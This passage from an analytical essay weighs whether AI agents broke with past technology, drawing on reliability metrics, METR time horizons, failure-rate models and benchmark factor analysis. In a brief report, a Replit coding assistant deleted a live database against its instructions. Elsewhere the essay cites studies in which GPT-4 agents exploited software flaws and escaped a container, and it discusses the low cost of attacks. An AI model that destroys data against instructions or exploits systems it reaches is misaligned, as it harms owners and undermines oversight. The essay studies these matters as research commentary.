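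The contrast is slightly overstated, because DARPA's machines patched software within seconds and the GPT-4 agent rarely succeeded without a description of the flaw, though the survey also cites a follow-up in which teams of agents exploited unpublished flaws. The central point still holds. Preparing the softbot for a new service meant writing a logical model of it, and preparing Mayhem for its contest took a team of specialists. Fang and colleagues used one short program to attack websites, exploit flaws in Python packages and escape from a container, a sealed-off environment in which a program runs.

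But generality comes in degrees. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor picture the history of computing as a ladder on which each rung reduces the effort of getting a computer to do a new task. Machine learning, for example, replaced hand-written rules with training examples. A language model that takes instructions in plain words is a higher rung on the same ladder. The GPT-4 agent still failed in two cases, once on a website whose menus it could not work and once possibly because the flaw description was in Chinese.

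The reply that agents are general also seems to support an earlier turning point than its proponents want. The chatbots of 2022 already took requests on any subject in ordinary language, so if generality is the break with the past, it came when models learned to handle language, and agents inherited it. Agents add the ability to act, which chatbots lack by themselves but the narrower softbot already had. Combining the two abilities could well have large effects without requiring one that neither system had.

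### Invention, application and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor make the slow-use argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). By "normal" they do not mean minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They divide the path from a discovery to its effects into stages:

- Invention is the development of new methods, such as language models, that make AI more capable.
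- Innovation is the building of products and applications on those methods.
- Adoption is the decision of a person or a firm to use a product.
- Diffusion is the wider process by which adoption grows. It may require changes to firms, laws and habits.

In the web server example, the invention is a model that can read an error message, and the innovation is a coding agent with a harness and permission rules. Adoption happens when the administrator lets the agent restart the server. Diffusion is well advanced once hosting companies have reorganized their night shifts around such agents and contracts specify who pays if an agent deletes the online shop.

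Different factors limit the speed of each stage. Narayanan and Kapoor use electricity as a historical example. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electric motors barely showed in productivity figures. Factory owners gained little by electrifying the old layout, and the benefits came only after they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained people.

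Innovation can also be slow when mistakes do serious harm. AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars also improved by repeatedly driving, collecting data and driving better, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how far each round could go. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the "capability-reliability gap", the difference between what a system can do and what it does dependably, a major barrier to useful agents.

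They have also applied the argument to models that act. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, had learned through reinforcement learning to search the web and use tools while it reasoned. *AGI is not a milestone*, published in May 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, accepts that this was o3's key innovation but denies that it was a break. In their view, the model could manage only "generative tasks where errors have low cost", and nobody had yet released a useful agent for booking travel. The essay's subtitle denies that any "capability threshold" will lead to sudden impacts, which rules out a threshold in the use of AI, whereas Newport's argument was mainly about the models.

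Software is a hard case for this view because agents have spread quickly there. In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, Newport, a leading sceptic about the models' abilities, surveyed more than 300 software developers and found that most had gone from writing code to instructing agents. He called the speed of the change "stunning". His survey is some of the better evidence against the claim that adoption is slow, at least in software.

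Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, answer that software work is a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". They argue that AI compresses the execution in the middle, but that deciding what to build and delivering it will stay hard to automate however capable the models become. In the web-server case, the agent makes the repair, but someone still has to judge whether the old server is worth keeping and answer to the shop if payments fail. This may be right about jobs, but Newport's survey is about a different question, because a trade can change how it works very quickly and still employ the same people.

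The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the main published reply, disputes both the slow spread of advanced AI and the strictness of the speed limits. Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, raised a narrower objection in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a conversation with Narayanan. They agree that replacing the last job could take a very long time. Cotra is more concerned with where the first explosive consequences appear, and points out that regulation and caution do not restrain criminals the way they restrain hospitals.

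The agent in the GPT-4 study failed in 60% of its attempts. That would make it a poor employee, but it might be adequate for an attacker, because a failed attempt costs little and the next one may work. Fang and colleagues put the cost at $3.52 per attempt, or about $8.80 for each successful exploit. The need for reliability slows down people who have to deal with an agent's mistakes, but attackers can leave those mistakes to others.

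In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor separate their argument about jobs, which relies on limits to how fast AI diffuses, from their argument about misuse, which relies on resilience, meaning defences spread across society. Slow diffusion alone therefore does not show that society will be protected from attackers, and that conclusion also requires defenders to do the necessary work in time.

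### Measuring reliability

"Reliability" could become an excuse that fits any result, so it helps that Narayanan and Kapoor's group has tried to measure it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, take four properties from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- consistency, or whether an agent does the same thing when it repeats a task
- robustness, or whether it copes with rephrased instructions and faulty tools
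- predictability, or whether its stated confidence matches its results
- safety, which here means only how often it breaks set rules and how much harm this does

Their measure of consistent outcomes shows how reliability differs from accuracy. An agent that succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task scores (2p − 1)² on that task, and its overall score is the average across all tasks. Suppose one agent always solves six of ten tasks and always fails the other four. It scores 1 on every task, so its overall score is 1. A second agent solves each task in 60% of its attempts, so it scores (1.2 − 1)² = 0.04 on every task and 0.04 overall. Both agents are right 60% of the time, but only the first agent's user can learn which tasks to give it.

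The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant. τ-bench imitates customer service for an airline, and the researchers kept only 26 of its 50 tasks because the rest contained errors. Each agent repeated each task five times. The researchers also tested the agents with reworded instructions, changed data formats, and tools that failed a fifth of the time.

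Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in overall reliability over 24 months of releases, moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Newer models judged their own confidence better and broke fewer rules. Most models handled tool failures well, but many still did worse when a request was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because large models have more ways of reaching a solution.

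That last finding points to a problem with the overall score. A third of the consistency score depends on taking the same path every time, and another third on using the same resources. An agent would lose points if it always repaired the web server but used different commands and amounts of resources each time. The shop's owner would have no reason to object to that variation, though an auditor might. The researchers also used only one harness for each benchmark, and 26 tasks is a small sample. The evidence is stronger for outcomes alone, where consistency was low for every model. There does seem to be a gap between ability and reliability, but its size depends a good deal on how one defines reliability.

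It's also unclear how strongly the gap holds back use. Rabanser and colleagues note that coding assistants became popular despite it, because a person checks the output. An agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest can be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working alone. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market to enforce this distinction, since badly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be good business. But people sometimes give an agent access before they discover its mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues cite a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database against its instructions. If people often approve an agent's actions without properly checking them, as the experiment with dangerous commands suggested, unreliable agents could spread faster than the slow-use argument implies.

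### What would prove each argument wrong

Newport does not propose a test of the continuity argument. He would discount what AI companies say until outsiders can verify it, so he would at least need independent results. Proponents of the argument must also claim more than that a predecessor exists, because a determined critic can nearly always find one. A fair test would run a new model and a series of older ones on the same tasks, with the same harness and budget, and give credit for partial progress. It would count against continuity if the older models made no progress at all and the new one succeeded, or if the new one did far better than the earlier results predicted. The GPT-4 study used fixed tasks and a fixed harness, but its scoring was all-or-nothing.

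Narayanan has been more definite about the slow-use argument. In the conversation with Cotra in April 2025, he agreed that several developments would count against his view:

- a general personal assistant, in 2025 or 2026, that could send e-mails and book flights without special set-up, and that people would want to use
- an agent reliable enough to do the shopping or plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell
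- skill from games or simulations that carried over to open-ended work, or a real-world ability such as driving that a company had developed almost entirely in the laboratory
- AI companies letting their own systems act as team leads, handle purchasing and move large sums of money

He called the evidence in the last case "really strong". Anthropic says Claude's screen skills spread from a few simple programs to other software and, if that is right, it is at least a hint of the kind of transfer he described. On the other side, Narayanan and Kapoor argue from two case studies, in an August 2026 essay listed in *At a glance*, that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research.

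Their newsletter post *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) says that neither a disappointing release nor a breakthrough should change readers' minds about the thesis, because it concerns what happens after a capability exists. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems come to improve themselves repeatedly. They also say that if they are wrong, whatever the reason, they are more likely to be wrong about the whole view than about a small part of it, because its parts are closely connected.

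The guide also announces a plan to detect when agents have "crossed capability thresholds for transformative real-world impacts". This is in tension with the claim, made only four months earlier, that no threshold leads to sudden impacts. The authors reconcile the two by treating such thresholds as necessary but not always sufficient, and they expect that reaching one would challenge their theory much more than any benchmark has so far.

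## The view that steady gains crossed a threshold

The thresholds that Narayanan and Kapoor plan to look for do not require a sudden change in the models. A third view is that the models improved steadily, as the sceptics say, but people felt the result abruptly because a long job can fail at any of its steps. An agent that gets most steps right is nearly useless for such a job, while a slightly better one can usually finish it.

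### A hundred steps in a row

If an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never repairs an error, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than one percentage point to its score on single steps, but it raises the chance of completing a 100-step task from about 37% to about 90%. The task length it completes half the time, n = ln 0.5 / ln p, grows from about 69 steps to about 693.

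In the table below, the error rate halves from each row to the next.

| Errors per step | Run length finished half the time | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 8 steps | 0.02% |
| 4% | 17 steps | 2% |
| 2% | 34 steps | 13% |
| 1% | 69 steps | 37% |
| 0.5% | 138 steps | 61% |
| 0.25% | 277 steps | 78% |

The run length doubles in every row, but the chance of finishing 100 steps stays near zero for two rows and then climbs to 61% over the next three. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that pace, the climb from 2% to 61% would take about 13 months. That is fast but gradual, though someone who tried an agent once a year could see it go from hopeless to useful between two tries.

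Users' decisions can make the change sharper. Say an administrator needs 30 minutes to repair a server by hand, or 10 minutes to brief an agent and check its work. If the agent succeeds with probability q, trying it first takes 10 + 30(1 − q) minutes on average, which is less than 30 only if q is above one third. Improving the agent's success rate from 30% to 40% cuts the average from 31 minutes to 28, so the administrator has reason to go from never using the agent to always using it. These times vary between administrators, so they would not all switch together.

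### A half-life for agents

The same reasoning works with time instead of steps. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. Its success rate on a task of human length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the agent's 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's.

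The formula also gives the horizon at any other success rate. The 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/70 of it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours for public models. For that horizon, Ord's formula predicts an 80% horizon of about 8.7 hours and a 99% horizon of about 23 minutes.

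METR also estimates 80% horizons, so part of this can be checked. Ord gives METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives those for GPT-5. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from METR's (2026) review of its own statistical choices.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon by Ord's formula | 80% horizon by METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
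| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 3.9 hours | a little over 1 hour |

Ord's formula overestimates performance each time, and by more for the newer models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time-horizon measure, had already found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The formula implies they should be about three times shorter.

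### Unequal tasks and repaired errors

One explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks are hard for an agent, with a half-life of one hour, and the other half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. The agent finishes about half of all three-hour tasks, because it completes 88% of the easy ones and 12% of the hard ones. But it reaches 80% only on tasks of about 40 minutes, which is 0.22 of its 50% horizon instead of the 0.32 expected if every task had the same half-life. Mixing the two kinds of task is enough to produce the mismatch, even though the failure rate stays constant within each task.

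There is good evidence that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task of a given length were equally hard, Ord's formula would give each of these tasks a success rate between 40% and 63%. Given six attempts at each task, GPT-5 would then succeed every time or fail every time on fewer than one task in ten.

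The other explanation is that agents repair some of their errors. In the earlier web-server example, the agent tests the configuration before restarting the server, so it could have caught a bad edit. If an agent errs in 1% of its steps but catches and repairs nine out of ten errors, its steps are in effect 99.9% reliable. The failure rate might also fall during a task, because an agent that has worked for an hour without failing has probably understood the problem.

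Hamilton (2026) tried to measure this by fitting a Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ), to METR's data. The parameter s sets the time scale, and a κ below 1 means the failure rate falls as a task goes on. κ was below 1 for every model and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. It was about 0.37 for humans, which Hamilton took as a sign that people are better at correcting errors. Ord was persuaded, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) he withdrew the constant failure rate.

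This revision greatly shortens the horizons at high reliability. With κ at 0.6, a 27-hour horizon at 50% implies about 4 hours at 80% and less than a minute and a half at 99%, compared with Ord's original 99% estimate of 23 minutes. METR's type of curve fits the data about as well as Hamilton's, but its 99% horizons are about twenty times longer. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks.

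The evidence for repair is weaker than it looks. Ord noted in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern as a falling failure rate. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that whenever METR's curve is shallow enough, it can come from tasks whose failure rates fall, stay constant or rise, so better measurement of the curve would not show which is happening.

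Repeated attempts at the same task provide more information. Zhao used them to reanalyse METR's data and found no sign of a falling rate, and for some leading models found signs of a rising one. But this result depends on the assumption that the first part of a long task is no harder than the same part on its own. Zhao tested the assumption with a chain of small calculations, using the open model Qwen3-8B. When the task was 24 steps long, 697 of 800 attempts got every step right. When the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step task, only 573 did. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Unequal difficulty is therefore well established, but we cannot tell from the published horizons how much repair contributes.

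Some of the mismatch may also come from how METR fits its curves, because a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten a whole curve. When METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that the model never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. That would bring the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon back to about a quarter, where it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

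A flatter curve makes the threshold less abrupt. Under Ord's original formula, the success rate on tasks of a fixed length rises from 20% to 80% in about three doublings of the horizon, or one year at METR's pace since 2023. If METR's curve for Opus 4.6 kept its shape as models improved, the same rise would take about seven doublings, or two and a half years. Models could still go quickly from always failing at a particular task to always succeeding, but this would happen at different times for different tasks.

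### Simple steps, many times over

The formula pⁿ holds only if p stays the same throughout a task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether it does, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a dictionary that matched common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

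All but the smallest models did the first step almost perfectly. But Qwen3-32B, the best model in this part of the study, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs. Larger models lasted longer, even though the smaller ones could already do each step. This supports the main idea of the threshold view, since a test of only the first step would have shown almost no difference between models that differed greatly over many steps.

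But accuracy per step also fell as the runs went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the model made. They called this self-conditioning. Very large models handled a long, correct history almost perfectly but still did worse when the history contained errors. Removing old turns from the prompt helped, and a harness can do this.

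Models that write out their reasoning before they answer did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 held up even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. They could also carry out many more steps in a single reply. The largest number of additions each model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy was 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the simple formula held, GPT-5 would make one error in about 9,800 steps and Gemini one in about 540.

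Sinha and colleagues conclude that if an agent's value depends on the length of the tasks it can finish, investment in larger models may pay off even when scores on short questions have almost stopped rising. But their results partly undermine the claim that the gains were steady. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps when it had to answer directly, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100. Such a large difference looks like the effect of a new method, not of many small gains in p.

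Adding numbers is also very different from repairing servers. A real task offers many possible actions and often has more than one correct plan. The researchers' scoring also gave the model no credit for correcting an earlier mistake. However, they did find self-conditioning in more realistic tests of agents, including web shopping.

### The older dispute over emergence

Researchers had a similar argument about text-only models a few years earlier. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In multi-digit arithmetic, for example, scores stayed near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply.

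*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, replied that the scoring could create the jump. A test that requires an exact answer gives no credit for four correct digits out of five. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, it gets a five-digit answer right with probability p⁵. That is 0.2% for p = 0.3, 8% for p = 0.6 and 59% for p = 0.9. When the researchers scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the improvement became much smoother. They also made image models appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them strictly enough.

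Wei and colleagues had already considered that all-or-nothing scores might hide gradual progress, so the two papers disagree less about the data than about what counts as an ability. A jump in agents' pass rates is therefore weak evidence of a difference in kind. One example is GPT-4's lead in the 2024 study of software flaws, which also gave no partial credit.

### When half a repair is worth nothing

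Partial credit is useful for studying how a model improves, but it may not matter to a shop owner. In the web-server example, the configuration file is correct after the third turn. An agent that stops there has done much of the work, but the website is still down, so customers cannot buy anything. An all-or-nothing score is the right measure of what the agent achieves, and a jump in that score is a real jump. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is therefore compatible with a threshold in use, and it even explains how steady gains can produce one.

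However, many half-finished jobs have some value. An agent that finds a missing semicolon and then fails has still saved the administrator most of the search. Other unfinished jobs are worse than nothing, such as when an agent moves half of a shop's orders to a new database and stops. The threshold is less abrupt when a person can easily take over where the agent stopped, because agents then become useful gradually, first as assistants. All-or-nothing scoring is more accurate when the agent works alone at night.

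A more basic difficulty is that nobody has a natural unit of capability. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that calling one model a "big leap" over another requires a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always means the same amount of extra heat. In the table of 100-step tasks, the same agent shows diminishing returns in accuracy per step, a steady doubling in run length, and a steep climb in the chance of finishing. The claim that capability grew smoothly while its effects jumped therefore depends partly on which column one calls capability. Effects are easier to measure, since one can count the hours of work that people hand over.

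### Dating the change

Some people who work closely with coding agents place the change around the end of 2025. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a piece on software engineering (SWE) from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says that Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2, two models from the last months of 2025, were better than its author had expected. That surprise alone did not change the author's mind much, because some models are bound to be larger jumps than others. But Opus 4.6 exceeded expectations again early in 2026, and demonstrations showed agents completing very large tasks with only moderately sophisticated software around them.

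Ajeya Cotra, who had by then joined METR, had a similar experience. In January 2026 she forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she thought this was far too low, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, though the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66. It had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and she now guessed the horizon would pass 100 hours by December. METR's November figure of 27 hours is much closer to her January forecast. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that progress can feel like a break from the trend even when it stays close to an earlier forecast.

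Both accounts emphasize what agents can sometimes do over what they do reliably. Ord noticed that Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, which counts against the view that agents crossed a threshold of reliability with that model.

An unreliable agent can still be useful on the tasks to which Redwood Research limits itself, those that are easy and cheap to verify. If a program can check the result, the user can discard failures and try again. If attempts were independent, an agent that succeeds half the time would succeed at least once in five attempts 97% of the time. But real attempts are not independent. If an agent always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third, and has an even chance on each attempt at the rest, five attempts raise its success rate only from 50% to about 66%.

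Other users felt the change at other times. In October 2024, Ethan Mollick compared using Claude's first screen agent to delegating a task. In 2026, he described another shift in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He had asked several models to build a map of travel times from cities around the world, and none had done "an even halfway useful job" until Claude Fable, the first publicly released model of the Mythos class. It collected data on more than 2,200 flights and built a working map. On a separate project, it worked for nine and a half hours. Mollick wrote, "I no longer steer; I commission." This is one expert's impression, and he had early access and chose the projects himself, but he felt his role change at two points well over a year apart.

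The main objection to giving the threshold a date is that it depends on the task and on how often the user can accept failure. METR estimates that, on software jobs that take a person an hour, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could succeed half the time in early 2025 and Opus 4.6 could succeed 80% of the time in February 2026. Even a 27-hour horizon would not be enough for 99% reliability on these jobs under Ord's original formula, and his revised one is stricter. The dates are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that if the human times were systematically wrong by about as much as people differ from one another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At METR's pace, that would shift each date by about five months.

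The differences between kinds of work are larger still. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. Its November tests also included tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI may not have crossed any threshold yet for people whose work consists of such tasks.

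The objection rules out a single turning point for everyone, but not a more modest version of the view, under which people should hand over short jobs before long ones, jobs that are easy to check before jobs that need judgement, and jobs where failure would do little harm before jobs where it would do a lot. The large share of software engineering in Anthropic's sample of agent activity fits this order. It would also fit a simpler explanation, that programmers built the first agents for their own work.

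## Whether acting is a separate ability from writing and reasoning

On the threshold view, agents became useful because of the same gains that made models better at everything else. If acting were a separate ability, that view would be wrong, and scores on question-and-answer tests would be poor predictors of scores on agent tasks. Researchers can now check this because they have run hundreds of models on dozens of tests.

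### Counting abilities in a table of scores

The usual tool is principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the differences in a table of numbers. In this invented table, two tests need only a written answer and two need action.

| Model | Exam questions | Mathematics | Server repair | Web errands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
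| C | 60 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| D | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The average on every test is 50. The method subtracts it, so A's row becomes −20 throughout and B's becomes −10, −10, +10, +10. It then gives each test a weight, multiplies each model's results by the weights and adds them up. It chooses the weights that spread these totals out most, with the squares of the weights summing to 1 because otherwise larger weights would always increase the spread. Here each test gets a weight of 0.5, which puts A at −40, B and C at 0, and D at +40. This first component accounts for 80% of the variance in the table. Researchers call a component a general capability factor when it has positive weights on nearly every test and accounts for much of the variation.

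The second component must be uncorrelated with the first. Its weights are −0.5 for the two written tests and +0.5 for the two that need action. B scores +20 on it, C scores −20 and the other two score 0. It accounts for the remaining 20%.

A strong general factor can therefore coexist with a separate ability to act. In this table, exam scores and server repair have a correlation of 0.6, or 0.8 by rank alone, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That agreement comes entirely from A, which is bad at everything, and D, which is good at everything. Anyone who used exam scores to choose between B and C would pick the worse repairer.

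### "Claudiness"

The research institute Epoch AI ran this analysis on real scores in late 2025 and reported in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* that one component captured about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar. GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, had a weight of 0.30, and the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath had 0.19. SWE-bench Verified, on which agents fix real software bugs, was in between at 0.23. Models that answered science questions well also tended to be good at fixing software.

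The main weights in the second component were these:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated firm | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a desktop | 0.37 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |
| OSWorld | Operating a desktop | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a game | 0.33 |
| VPCT | Predicting physical events from pictures | −0.28 |
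| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | −0.26 |

Greg Burnham, who wrote the essay, first interpreted this component as "good at agentic tasks" but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. A colleague said, "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on the component were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o.

This looks like the second component in the invented table, but is much less clear. It was only borderline significant compared with what the method finds in random numbers. Its main weights don't include SWE-bench Verified, although that is an agent task. The two desktop tests require a model to read a screen, yet doing well on vision tests lowers a model's score on this component.

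Most models lacked scores on some benchmarks. Epoch kept only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimated each missing score from the five most similar models, giving the closest the most weight. For a Claude model, those were probably often other Claude models, so the method may have exaggerated how similar the family's models are.

Burnham describes two possible reasons for the large general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are independent and developers must improve each one separately, but they work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Burnham takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent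 world, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics.

Even in a contingent world, acting would not be a special case, because mathematics and vision would be just as separate from each other as acting and writing.

### How far one number goes

A simpler check is to compare how different tests rank models. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73. It was 0.79 for tests in the same category and 0.68 for tests in different ones. But the categories were mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", so the comparison didn't separate tests of acting from tests of answering. The rankings in the invented table agree slightly more closely than those in Epoch AI's comparison, even though the table contains two abilities.

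Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assumed outright that each model has a single capability C and asked how well this fits. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the predicted score is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The researchers fitted this to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single number explained 81% of the variation on average.

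Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its capability predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this pattern weak evidence that the companies optimise their models for different things.

The same capability number explained 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), which come from agent tasks. Scores on the science questions of GPQA Diamond alone explained 75%. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, another agent test, predicted the time horizons worse than guessing the average, though this may be because too few models had both results. If acting were one separate ability, scores on one agent test should predict scores on another better than science questions do.

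Other sets of benchmark scores also produce one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), Louis Zhu of the University of Oxford analysed 96 model configurations that had taken the same twelve tests. Four of the tests were "economic" benchmarks of professional work and tool use, such as working in a command line and handling customer service at a bank. The first component explained 79.4% of the variance, and the four economic tests did not form a factor of their own. They correlated with the academic tests almost as strongly as with one another.

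Zhu then predicted each economic score from the other eleven tests. With the best-fitting linear methods, three factors predicted these scores slightly better than one did, and they also predicted the other eight tests better. With methods based on decision trees, three factors predicted the economic scores worse than one did. The scores therefore seem to have more than one dimension, but the extra dimensions do not separate acting from answering.

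A researcher can also decide in advance to look for several abilities. A version of Epoch's index from September 2026 has four axes: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, older question-and-answer tests and agent work. It predicts held-out scores much better than a version with one axis. But it includes human test-takers, who are good at the puzzles and bad at the science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern, so some of the improvement may come from separating people from machines. Only 6% of the possible scores were available. Repeated runs produced consistent axes only after the modellers assumed an order among the human groups and expected each new model to improve on its predecessor. An agent axis is thus a reasonable way to describe the data, but it depends partly on the modellers' choices.

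### Predicting agents from written tests

Predicting how well a model will act before seeing it do so is a harder test than factor analysis, which describes existing scores. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) made an early attempt in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. Across 77 models, three components explained about 97% of the variance on ordinary benchmarks, and the first alone explained nearly 80%. The researchers computed similar components for chat models and, leaving out the strongest models, fitted an S-shaped curve from these components to scores on two collections of agent tasks. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's scores on both. HumanEval, a short programming test, had one of the largest weights among the ordinary benchmarks.

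This was a success, but the test was not demanding. The test set contained only the top tenth of models on each collection, and GPT-4 was far ahead of most others at nearly everything, so predicting that the best model would also be the best agent would have been roughly right.

Later studies have had mixed results. In *APTBench*, Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) found six models that scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but whose finished versions differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. This is weak evidence that acting is a separate ability, because the MMLU scores were too close together to predict much and came from base models, before the developers' later training.

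Qin and colleagues then turned records of successful agent work into written questions. For the web server, a question would include the error message and the configuration file, and the model would have to give the next command. The model answers once and never sees the result. Scores on these questions, and on a second set about web research, correlated strongly with scores on SWE-bench Verified. So a written test can predict fairly well how a model will act if it covers the decisions that acting requires.

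*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) used models' results on 19 benchmarks, with nearly 60,000 questions in total, to select 100 questions for predicting scores on each of four agent tests. For a model left out of the selection, the predicted agent score was off by 3.8 points on average, and the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.81. Although agents in SWE-bench Verified repair code from text, the method relied heavily on visual puzzles and web-page images to predict their scores, because these separated the leading models best. One task can therefore predict another without using the same skill, as long as the same models happen to be good at both.

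*Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the weakest relationship between answering and acting. The researchers tested 15 recent models on seven abilities outside any agent environment, including knowledge, reasoning and finding information in long texts, and then had the models handle customer requests at a simulated bank. The seven scores predicted a model's success only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.42. The predictions were off by 6.9 points on average, compared with 8.5 for guessing the average for every model.

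The gap between 0.81 and 0.42 may be partly due to how the researchers left models out. Song and colleagues removed one model at a time, so Opus 4.5 was still in the data when they predicted Claude Opus 4.6's performance. Guo and colleagues removed the whole model family. If Claude models are better agents than their exam results suggest, only the first method can account for this, because it keeps other Claude models in the data.

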